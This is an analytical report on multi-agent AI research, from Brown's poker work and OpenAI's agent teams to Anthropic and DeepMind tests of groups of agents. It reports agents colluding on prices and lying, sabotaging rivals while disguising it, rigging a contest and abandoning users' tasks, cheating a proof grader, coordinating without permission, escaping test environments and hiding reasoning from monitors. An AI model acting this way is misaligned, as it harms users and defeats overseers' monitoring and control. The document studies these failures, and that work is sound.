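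Grants run for one or two years and can be as large as $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, so the full amount would pay for ten of the largest. Companies can take part but can't lead a project. The foundation also supports researchers earlier in their careers through its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, which offers $7,000 a year for computing and conferences.

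The funders won't support work on classical games and simple auctions unless the researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic language-model agents. They also exclude work that mainly makes agents more capable, including more capable of cooperating, if the safety analysis is secondary. Gathering and Wolfpack would probably not qualify today. A standard reputation system probably wouldn't either, because an owner whose agent gets a bad reputation might delete it and start again with a copy.

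Applications closed in August, and the partners planned to name the recipients in autumn 2026. News outlets do not appear to have reported any awards by early December.

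## OpenAI's path from poker and Diplomacy to reasoning models and agent teams

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a team of about 10,000 AI agents had solved a famous mathematics problem. Noam Brown, who works on OpenAI's multi-agent systems, spent his earlier career on poker and Diplomacy. He found that programs for those games played far better when they did more computation before each move, which became his main reason for wanting language models to reason at length before answering.

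### Search in Libratus and Pluribus

Brown built the poker program Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet as much as they have. The game is too large to solve in advance, so Brown and Sandholm computed a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only certain bet sizes. Libratus followed the blueprint early in each hand. In the later betting rounds it searched, calculating a new and more detailed strategy for the position it had reached.

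Suppose the pot holds $100 and the opponent bets $150, either with an unbeatable hand or as a bluff. The program's hand beats only the bluff. If the program calls with probability c, a bluff earns the opponent 100(1 − c) − 150c dollars on average, which is zero when c = 0.4. The program should therefore call 40% of the time.

Suppose the opponent bets $150, but the blueprint covers only bets of $100 and $200, for which the right calling rates are one half and one third. If the program treats the bet as $200, it calls too rarely, and each bluff earns the opponent about $17 on average. If it treats the bet as $100, it calls too often and loses extra money to strong hands. Search avoids both errors by solving for a bet of $150.

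Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm finished in 2019 after Brown had joined Facebook, beat professionals at six-player hold'em. With six players it could search only a few moves ahead, and the value of the position where the search stops depends on how everyone plays afterwards. Pluribus therefore assumed that each player could continue with the blueprint or with one of three variants that folded, called or raised more often. The blueprint cost less than $150 in cloud computing, so much of the program's strength came from computation during play.

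In the Latent Space interview, Brown said that in poker, Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi, thinking before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. He was recalling results from several projects, and the range is very wide, but even at the low end, search would take much less compute than training a larger model for the same gain.

### How much o1 owes to poker

o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, was its first reasoning model. It writes out a long line of reasoning before it answers, in which it can try different cases, rule some out and build on what it has found. A poker search instead adjusts the probabilities of a short list of legal moves until they are close to an equilibrium. The idea that carried over was to spend more test-time compute on each answer, not the algorithm.

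Brown certainly worked on o1. OpenAI credited him, along with others, in the launch video and in the system card, its safety report on the model. In *Noam Brown*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) called him one of the "foundational contributors" to what became o1. These credits don't show which of the ideas were his.

The Decoder goes further and describes o1 as a result of Brown's work on test-time compute. Brown's own account gives him a smaller role. Over a meal in late 2021, he told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that very capable AI was far away because language models had no general way of reasoning. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought it might not be that hard to find. Brown learned only later that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on it.

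Many researchers at OpenAI also had a different purpose. They expected to run out of training data before computing power, and hoped reinforcement learning would get more out of the data they had. In October or November 2023, after a series of gradually better results, Brown became convinced that the approach would work. He thinks it also needed better base models, since extra thinking would have done almost nothing for GPT-2.

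Brown's experience with poker explains why he believed in reasoning models, and he then helped to build one. There is little evidence that OpenAI needed the example of poker to develop them. Brown gave this account after o1 had succeeded, when it is easy to see one project as leading directly to the next, but his admission that he wrongly expected reasoning to take a long time makes the account more credible.

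OpenAI next raised a model's thinking time from seconds to hours, in a project that led to a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Alex Wei, another of Cicero's authors, proposed the project. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown recalls "a decent amount of skepticism" among colleagues.

Brown measures this progress by how long the same problems take a person. He estimated about 5 seconds for a school maths problem, one minute for a problem from a harder benchmark, 10 minutes for a competition question and 100 minutes for an olympiad problem. By his account, the length of problem that AI can manage grows about tenfold a year. 许 reports in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己* that this trend led Brown to expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem around 2028. There are seven of these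 problems, each with a $1 million prize.

### The aims of the multi-agent team

OpenAI began recruiting for its multi-agent team soon after o1 appeared. By June 2025, Brown was calling the team's name partly a misnomer, because it was also trying to get single models to think for hours or days instead of about 15 minutes.

Brown bases his case for using many agents on human history. People in the Stone Age had the same anatomy as people today but could not build a nuclear reactor. He attributes the difference to billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years, and compares today's AI systems to cavemen. He argues that billions of AIs could do far more than any current model if they could build up a civilisation in the same way. The analogy depends on agents being able to keep and pass on what they learn, but Brown declined to go into detail when the interviewer asked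 how they would do that.

### Why self-play is harder outside Go

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned from human games and then became stronger by searching during play. Its successor AlphaZero learned by self-play and went far beyond human ability. Language models have gone through stages similar to AlphaGo's, first training on human text and then reasoning, so the comparison might suggest that they need only self-play to become superhuman.

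Brown disagrees because Go is a two-player zero-sum game. Self-play in such a game leads towards a minimax strategy, which no opponent can beat on average, and Go players want such a strategy. In mathematics it isn't clear what game the models should play. A developer could reward one model for posing problems that another can't solve, but the first could then win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers every time. The solver might eventually learn long multiplication, but neither model would have learned any interesting mathematics.

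This is an argument against copying the reward from Go, but it doesn't rule out having models train one another. DeepMind's debate experiments trained a language model with a zero-sum reward and had some success, although the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Someone still has to choose a reward that leads to useful work, because few settings other than two-player zero-sum games come with one.

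Even in poker, minimax play is not always the most profitable. A human expert can find an opponent's weaknesses within about a dozen hands, while the programs of the mid-2010s needed around 10,000. Brown and Sandholm's programs didn't look for weaknesses and instead played a strategy that was very hard to beat. Brown took the same approach when he started on Diplomacy, but found that an agent has to adapt to the other players, much as someone at a table of French speakers should switch to French.

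Cicero did this with separate components that predicted each player's moves. Brown used to think any good agent would need such an explicit model of others. He now expects large general models to learn about other agents' motives without one, as they learn about the rest of the world. He also criticises much multi-agent research for relying on hand-built methods and ignoring the "bitter lesson". This is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods which use more computation eventually work best.

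General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy without special training, which is some evidence for this view. But they lack the readable plans that Brown had praised in Cicero, because a general model's expectations about other agents are somewhere in its network and perhaps in its written reasoning.

### Agents as parallel computation

A model usually gives better answers when it thinks for longer, but waiting three years for an answer is impractical. Brown told Patel that a team of agents can use more test-time compute without the wait. The team is less efficient than one agent working for longer, because none of its agents has all the information in its context.

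OpenAI has measured this loss only for small teams. Brown considers GPT-5.6 OpenAI's first model with a true multi-agent system, which uses four agents by default. In the Chinese translation by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*, he says that on some benchmarks four agents finished in half the time one agent needed. Four agents working half as long do twice the total work, so the user pays twice as much. Sixteen agents were slightly less efficient. Brown calls the speed-up a little less than proportional to the number of agents, but by these figures it is a lot less, since a proportional speed-up would make four agents four times as fast as one.

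The loss depends on the task. Agents can easily divide up a web search for a long report, and they can divide up mathematics fairly well. Brown doubts that 10,000 agents would write a better novel than one.

It also depends on how the agents communicate. In most systems, a coordinating agent splits up the task and gives each part to a subagent, which reports back when it has finished. Subagents working on related parts usually can't talk to each other, and one that doesn't understand its instructions must either guess or stop to ask. OpenAI instead lets any agent message any other, and the message goes straight into the recipient's context. Brown says that the agents worked out for themselves how to organise, and that some came to act like middle managers, though OpenAI gave them some guidance on sensible communication and their training data included a great deal about how people run organisations.

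OpenAI also trains the agents to be highly cooperative with each other. Brown's reason is that aligning a thousand agents that share one goal is the same problem as aligning one. He describes the alternative as training them to oppose and deceive each other. But if the shared goal is wrong, cooperation makes all of them pursue it, and agents that cooperate too readily are poor checks on one another. Brown says people at OpenAI disagree about this policy. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission. Brown attributes this to misaligned models, not to the use of many agents.

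Agent teams are now part of OpenAI's products. At its developer conference on 29 September 2026, the company introduced Dots, agents that work around the clock and can share a workspace with their users. It also gave outside developers tools for controlling several agents at once.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can. In their solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up, while its total energy stays finite.

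OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the run went:

1. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few others. It gave different versions of each problem to separate groups, so that some tried to prove that smooth flows stay smooth and others tried to disprove it.
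2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours.
3. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched them to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.
4. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
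5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of roughly 10,000 found the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The agents used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages. That is about one message per 48,000 tokens, which suggests they put far more effort into reasoning than into talking to each other. Many agents joined partway through, so the run was smaller than 10,000 agents working for the full 88 hours.

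OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The internal model's actual running costs are not public.

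### Credit for the proof

Brown gives the multi-agent part less than 10% of the credit. He thinks OpenAI succeeded because it had trained a very strong general model that could work for a long time, and that the agent team drew attention because it was new and eye-catching. He works on multi-agent systems, so he has no obvious reason to play them down. The Euler result also supports his view, because fewer than 100 agents using the same model solved a hard problem.

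Still, the 10% is Brown's estimate, not a measurement. OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent when he gave it, and he said that a thorough comparison at this scale would cost too much. If every fourfold increase in agents doubled the speed, as going from one to four did on some benchmarks, 10,000 agents would be about 100 times as fast as one, and a single agent would have needed about a year. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds that far, but on this rough estimate a single agent could have found the proof, though not within a week.

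People also chose which problems to attempt, moved agents to the most promising one and passed ideas between groups. A split between model and team leaves out these decisions.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had just solved another version of the Euler problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said that its model had solved Euler by completely different means, although Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It also says it is unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

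### What longer thinking means for safety tests

If a model's ability depends on how long it thinks, a safety test can miss dangerous abilities by giving the model too little time. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, Brown points out that a model with a budget of $10,000 can do much more than the same model with $10, and still more with $10 million. He says that AI companies' safety policies don't specify which budget to test. This is perhaps the most direct safety lesson from his poker work, where the same blueprint was much stronger with search than without it.

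Longer tasks also take longer to test. Brown told Patel that companies release new models about every two months, so once a model can work on one task for three months, they won't have time to test it fully before the next release.

Written reasoning helps with safety because people can read it and look for bad intentions. But according to 许, Brown warned that every time developers correct a model for something in its reasoning, they slightly increase the pressure on it to hide such thoughts. Brown said OpenAI already saw signs that reasoning was becoming harder to monitor.

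### Alignment methods that scale with compute

Stephen McAleer, a game theorist and co-author of the DeepNash paper, moved into alignment research. He argues that alignment methods must improve with computing power as fast as models do. Brown presented this argument in *High-Compute Alignment & Control* on behalf of McAleer, who couldn't attend the event, and pointed out his own disagreements with it.

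Developers used to train a model mainly on text, then use a fairly small amount of human feedback to make it behave well. Reasoning models also go through a large amount of reinforcement learning, which makes them more capable and, in McAleer's view, more focused on goals. He and Brown think a little alignment training at the end will not be enough, because the model may learn to tell that training apart from real work and behave well only during the training.

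McAleer proposes to do the alignment work during the main reinforcement learning, with a grader that is hard to fool. The grader learns to catch cheating by playing a zero-sum game against another model, the generator, which looks for ways to cheat that the grader will accept as honest work. In a programming task, for example, the generator might write code that recognises the visible tests and prints the expected answers. If the grader accepts the code, hidden tests expose the mistake and the grader learns from it. Developers could then use the trained grader to reward other models during training and to monitor them in use.

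The method needs a reliable way to tell whether the grader was fooled, such as the hidden tests. A grader trained on programming might do badly on business plans or advice, where no such test exists. McAleer puts methods that don't rely on known correct answers in a separate category, scalable oversight. He also wants a way to study whether the misalignment that arises during heavy reinforcement learning comes from exploiting the reward or from pursuing goals over long tasks.

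Brown disagrees with McAleer on two points. He thinks heavy reinforcement learning makes familiar problems such as reward hacking worse, but doesn't create a fundamentally new kind of problem. He is also more hopeful about using small, trusted models to monitor larger ones. McAleer expects the larger models to outsmart their monitors eventually, while Brown thinks the monitors may keep up because checking behaviour is easier than producing it.

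Experiments with mathematical problems partly support each of them. OpenAI's small verifier learned to catch a much larger prover's deliberate mistakes, while DeepMind's weaker judge, working without a critic, was easily manipulated. Unlike the judge, the verifier kept learning from known correct answers, so a small monitor may reliably check a stronger model only where such answers are available.

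## Tests of collusion, conflict and cheating in groups of agents

The businesses in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace didn't learn from one sale to the next, so the simulation couldn't show whether they would collude on prices. In August 2026 Anthropic tested for collusion directly, using a pricing game that economists have studied since the nineteenth century. It also put copies of Claude, its main model, into a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a conflict over a shared program. In September Google DeepMind reported that a way of cheating had spread in a group of 100 agents within half an hour.

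### Bertrand competition

In Bertrand competition, several sellers offer the same product and choose their prices simultaneously, and every customer buys from the cheapest. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for an item, and 100 customers are willing to pay up to $20. Sellers with the same price share the customers equally. If each seller can charge $20 or $19, their profits are as follows, the row seller's first:

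| | Charge $20 | Charge $19 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $20 | $500, $500 | 0, $900 |
| Charge $19 | $900, 0 | $450, $450 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because $19 is the better choice whatever the other seller does. The same reasoning then leads to $18, and so on down to $10. At $10, neither seller gains by changing price, since a higher price loses every customer and a lower one loses money on each sale. Competition between two sellers with equal costs is therefore enough to push the price down to cost.

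Repetition can prevent this. If three sellers all charge $20, each earns about $333 a round. A seller who undercuts the others by a cent earns almost $1,000 once, but nothing afterwards if the others respond by selling at cost from then on. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if the sellers expect the game to last at least three rounds on average, counting the current one. With eight sellers, each earns only $125 a round, so they need to expect at least eight rounds. Collusion should therefore be harder in larger groups.

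### Anthropic's pricing experiment

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. In one version, the agents could send each other private messages, and they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

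In another version, the agents could not communicate directly but could see each other's prices on a public board. They matched prices to the penny, which Anthropic also calls collusion.

The matching prices are much weaker evidence of collusion than the agreement. In Bertrand competition, sellers who compete fully also end up with identical prices, because they all charge cost. Customers in the example would be overcharged if every seller charged $18, but not if every seller charged $10.01. Anthropic doesn't report the prices, so the result fits either case. Copies of one model may also choose the same price because they reason alike. A better test would make one seller cut its price and check whether the others punish it and then return to a high price.

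*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that seller agents without a communication channel could drift into strategies that kept prices high, which makes silent collusion more plausible. Telling the agents not to collude often failed when collusion remained profitable and nothing in the environment enforced the instruction. This is a reason to change the rules of the market, for example by auditing prices, instead of relying on a prompt.

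Training can also affect whether agents collude and lie. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes how Claude formed illegal cartels and lied in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. When the company left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

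### Defecting together

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic attributes this to conformity, the tendency of agents with the same model and similar instructions to make the same choice even when they have many options. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name.

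With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a defector earns 5 only if the other player cooperates. Two copies that are certain to make the same choice can earn only 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so they should prefer to cooperate. But Anthropic doesn't give the payoffs or number of rounds for its game. If the agents knew which round was the last, standard theory predicts that they would all defect in it, because nobody could punish them afterwards. The result alone therefore doesn't show whether the agents were conforming or acting out of ordinary self-interest.

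Conformity did more visible damage when agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

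### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In its largest test of conflict, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one Python program. It told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language and didn't mention the others. Only one could succeed. The situation resembles the game of chicken, because each agent does best if the others give way, but none gets a working program if they all keep fighting. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs per model.

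Every model they tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, sometimes while disguising what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out
- by passivity, when all but one gave up
- by truce, when all three agreed on a solution
- without a settlement

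With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many apologised, undid what they had done and asked for a person to step in.

The 98% makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some of those runs one agent first won by force, then later reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action faster.

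A truce can also be a problem for the agents' users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the others accepted the result and abandoned their users' tasks. This ended the conflict, but the agents had made a decision that should have been left to their users.

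### One hundred mathematicians

According to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026), Google DeepMind's researchers set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates, not whether they cheat. They gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read every accepted proof in a shared library. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that any attempt would be rejected, but only the automatic grader enforced this.

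In the first 57 minutes, the group solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, and the grader accepted the result. The trick spread through the library, and 27 minutes later the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Clark, in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' breakdown of the agents:

| Behaviour | Share of agents |
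|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitating | 9% |
| Hesitated, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused to cheat and objected | 24% |
| Never learned of the trick | 62% |

Only 38 agents knew that they could cheat. Of these, 14 cheated and 24 objected. The objectors warned others, complained to the organisers, proposed repairs to the grader or stopped work in protest. A few of the agents that cheated after hesitating also reported the flaw. These figures come from a single run, so they don't show how often Gemini agents generally cheat. One agent suspected that the exercise was a test of its behaviour, and others may have acted differently if they suspected this too.

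The rules put honest agents at a disadvantage. A problem left the pool as soon as the grader accepted a proof, so an agent working on a genuine proof could lose the problem to an agent that submitted a fake one. Some agents saw fake proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. Cheating had become the best response for an agent that cared only about credit.

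The agents that objected could not challenge a proof, remove it from the library or punish whoever had submitted it, and nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints during the run. In DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments, by contrast, agents could make a move that hurt a player who had broken a contract, and this made most agreements reliable. Clark reports that the researchers now recommend giving agents a way to settle disputes and impose gradually increasing sanctions, in channels that people can inspect.

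### The teams behind the tests

Anthropic credits its experiments to the Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous behaviour in the company's most advanced models. The company names no individual authors, so it is unclear whether any game theorists took part. The post uses ideas from game theory and describes its open problems as ones of "interaction and mechanism design". Six Google DeepMind researchers wrote the paper on the 100 agents. Clark's account does not name them or connect them with the company's game theory team.

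The tests also need less game theory than the research on Stratego or Diplomacy did, since nobody had to compute an equilibrium. Researchers take a situation and a prediction from the theory, run the models, read what they write, and compare the result with the prediction. Game theorists, above all Noam Brown, have had a more visible part in interpreting such behaviour.

### Whether safe agents make a safe group

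In 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently on a cybersecurity test found one another and coordinated without permission, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

Brown thinks the core problem was the models' values. According to 许, Brown also blamed weak isolation, monitoring that was switched off and a general tendency to underestimate AI. Brown wants models to cheat or scheme in almost none of their tests, and considers 1% too high.

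Arithmetic supports that standard. One agent was enough to start the cheating in DeepMind's experiment, and a larger group is more likely to include such an agent. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of starting to cheat, the chance that at least one does is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) in a group of 100 and almost 100% in a group of 1,000.

Anderson argues that a group can lack safety properties that each of its members has. In the clearest example, a hacking group split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. An agent with good values might refuse the whole campaign but has no reason to refuse one part that looks harmless. Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can resist correction even if each agent accepts it individually.

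A second argument is that copies of one model may all fail in the same circumstances, whereas the 63% figure holds only if agents fail independently. A 1% failure rate could then mean that no agent fails in 99 situations and every agent fails in the hundredth. Anderson recommends that developers use a different model, preferably from a different family, to monitor agents.

The OpenAI incident does not settle the disagreement. Some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, which suggests the group made them worse. But Anderson acknowledges the agents were unlikely to find one another unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Both sides accept that training may have contributed. Brown suspects the agents cooperated because OpenAI had rewarded them for cooperating in other settings.

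DeepMind's experiment partly supports each side. Nine of the 14 agents that cheated did so without persuasion, which fits Brown's explanation. The other five switched to cheating after seeing other agents cheat successfully, which a test of a single agent could not have revealed.

The most direct evidence comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams. Ten were consulting problems based on real enforcement cases, in which the most profitable plan would harm people, and two were software projects. Teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics in all 12 tasks. In a task about increasing a simulated bank's earnings from loans, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales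 from 0 to 1. A team of agents using the same model scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

The agents in a team focused on their own parts of the task, and none was responsible for the ethics of the whole. Some ignored colleagues who emailed concerns, or left them out of later discussions. The gap on the consulting tasks was much smaller with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. So better models may remove much of the problem, as Brown's view implies, but a developer would still have to test the team to find out.

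Groups can also do badly without bad intentions. Anthropic gave teams of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that the shared ones favoured the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Teams of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, and teams of the other models 17% to 36%. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) found a similar loss in four everyday settings, such as a group food order. Results were worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Requiring agents to read their messages before placing an order fixed some of the failed orders.

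The general claim that a group of safe agents can still be unsafe is better supported than Brown's view of the main cause of the OpenAI incident, though Brown may well be right. An agent with good values can still contribute to a harmful plan if it sees only a harmless part of it, so developers need to test and monitor the group as well as its members.

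## Did this research mainly advance safety or capabilities?

Companies have so far used this research mainly to advance capabilities and products. The table compares ten lines of work. In the last column, "motive" means researchers only named safety or good conduct as a reason for the work, and "research" means they built or tested it to supervise or restrain AI systems.

| Line of work | Stated purpose at the time | Main use since | Connection to safety |
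|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's equilibrium methods (PSRO, DeepNash) | General intelligence and large real-world problems | Game-playing programs and better solvers | Motive at most |
| Meta's Cicero | Cooperation between people and AI | Studies of deception, and ideas for language models | Motive |
| The consensus game | More truthful and consistent answers | Further research on decoding | Motive |
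| Nash learning and equilibrium ratings | Alignment with preferences, and rankings that are hard to distort | Academic work on training and evaluation | Motive |
| Debate and prover-verifier games | Supervision of systems more capable than the judge | Oversight experiments | Research |
| Google's auctions | Efficient marketplaces | Selling advertisements, though not yet token by token | None |
| Microsoft's work on markets | Better markets, and later a way to find agents' failures | A public simulation for researchers | Research, in part |
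| DeepMind's work on cooperation | Understanding how self-interested agents cooperate | Test suites and a call for safety proposals | Motive at first, research now |
| OpenAI's reasoning and multi-agent work | Better reasoning | Reasoning models and agent teams | None, by stated purpose |
| Tests of agent groups at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Understanding how groups collaborate and fail | Advice on testing and monitoring | Research |

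None of these is confirmed to have been used to safeguard a real system. The closest case is Anthropic's decision to leave out training that seemed to encourage Claude to form cartels.

### The case for capabilities

This research has had its largest practical effects on advertising and reasoning models, and companies had commercial reasons to fund work on both. The game-playing programs earned their developers prestige instead.

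Labs and researchers often linked this work to safety only years later. DeepMind's 2017 announcement of its work on cooperation suggested uses in economics and traffic, and the lab's call for safety proposals came nine years later. Noam Brown remarked on how controllable Cicero was in 2025, more than two years after Meta announced it. Debate is the clear exception, because its inventors were working on safety from the start.

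Companies still have strong reasons to make agents work together. In 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not so surprised", because collaboration between agents is a trend in the industry. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication started as a generalisation from multi-agent training (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). If so, training meant to make agents more useful contributed directly to a safety failure.

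### Critch's ratings of research fields

Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, rated ten fields in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). The main score is for how much new work in a field would help to prevent risks comparable to human extinction. Another is for how much a researcher who cares about such risks would learn from the field. These are the scores for five of the ten:

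| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Critch's main reason for the helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 4/10 | Companies will mostly use it to sell products and advertisements |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 6/10 | Companies will mostly use it to run fleets of fast-moving machines |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3/10 | 8/10 | It could help with ethical problems, but people could also misuse it |
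| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7/10 | 7/10 | Society will need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | Institutions can cooperate more easily if they can inspect each other's systems |

Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which includes PSRO and DeepMind's experiments with apples and wolves, gets a fairly high score for education. Critch thinks researchers learn from it first-hand how hard it is to get a group of agents to behave well.

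Critch counts mechanism design and algorithmic game theory as parts of computational social choice, so nearly the same mathematics can score 2 when researchers use it to train the players and 7 when they use it to write rules for them. But Google's token auction is also mechanism design, and its purpose is to serve advertisers, so a field's score can't settle whether a particular project helps. Critch also calls the scores "entirely subjective".

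Critch's low opinion of preference learning, the field that includes Nash learning, depends partly on the assumption that companies release a product once it is reliable enough. If a company will release an assistant once it handles 99% of requests properly, research that makes assistants more reliable brings the release forward, but the released product is still 99% reliable. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, objected in the comments on the post that if companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, some of the improvement will reach the public as a more reliable product. Critch replied that other qualities hardly matter in these decisions compared with reliability.

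Critch applies the same objection to most research on aligning one model with one user, which would make much of what AI companies call safety work unhelpful. Christiano replies that such research gives developers more control over what their systems try to do, and so directly reduces the risk of capable AI doing things that nobody wants. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, also disagreed with Critch's ranking of the risks. A reader who agrees with Christiano and Shah would have reason to rate Nash learning higher than Critch would, provided that it improves a developer's control.

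### The case for safety

The research on debate made a vague worry about supervising very capable systems precise enough to study, and it showed where the first proposal fails. The experiments on groups of agents revealed problems that tests of a single agent would have missed, such as the spread of cheating among DeepMind's 100 mathematician agents.

Researchers in this field also gave an early warning. In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* pointed out that developers were testing AI systems in isolation although the systems would soon interact. It warned that groups of agents could combine or collude to develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member had. Seven of its 44 authors were at Google DeepMind, including Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Georgios Piliouras, who had worked on cooperation, ranking and debate respectively. (The report notes that its authors don't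 necessarily endorse every claim in it.)

OpenAI's agents did something like this 17 months later. The warning was good, but it seems to have had little effect on practice. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI's teams had noticed agents taking unexpected actions and escaping their test environments as early as May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

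### Would reasoning models have come anyway?

The research on poker deserves little blame or credit for speeding up AI if reasoning models would have appeared at about the same time without it. There is fairly good evidence that they would have at OpenAI, because Ilya Sutskever and others there were already working on the problem when Brown still thought it would take a long time. Latent Space also mentions an unconfirmed 2021 project, codenamed GPT-Zero, that explored test-time compute.

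It is harder to say what would have happened without OpenAI. DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released reasoning models after o1, so they were able to use the method, but by then they knew it worked. Brown recalls someone who left OpenAI for a competitor before the announcement and thought OpenAI was overestimating its new models. After o1 came out, the competitor changed its whole research agenda. That company, at least, would probably have taken longer to develop reasoning models without OpenAI's example.

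Reasoning models would therefore probably have come anyway, but perhaps later. Even a short delay could be valuable if safety researchers used the time well. The poker research may account for only a small part of the difference in timing, since it was one influence among several at one company.

The same argument applies to safety research, but probably with less force. Many companies will pay for stronger agents, so one team's contribution is easy to replace. Fewer have an immediate reason to pay for tests that might delay a product. A modest contribution to a neglected field can therefore make more difference than a large one to a crowded field. Critch expected the neglect of multi-agent reinforcement learning to fall from 4/10 in 2020 to 0/10 by 2030, and that of computational social choice to fall only from 5/10 to 4/10.

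### How cooperative skill can do harm

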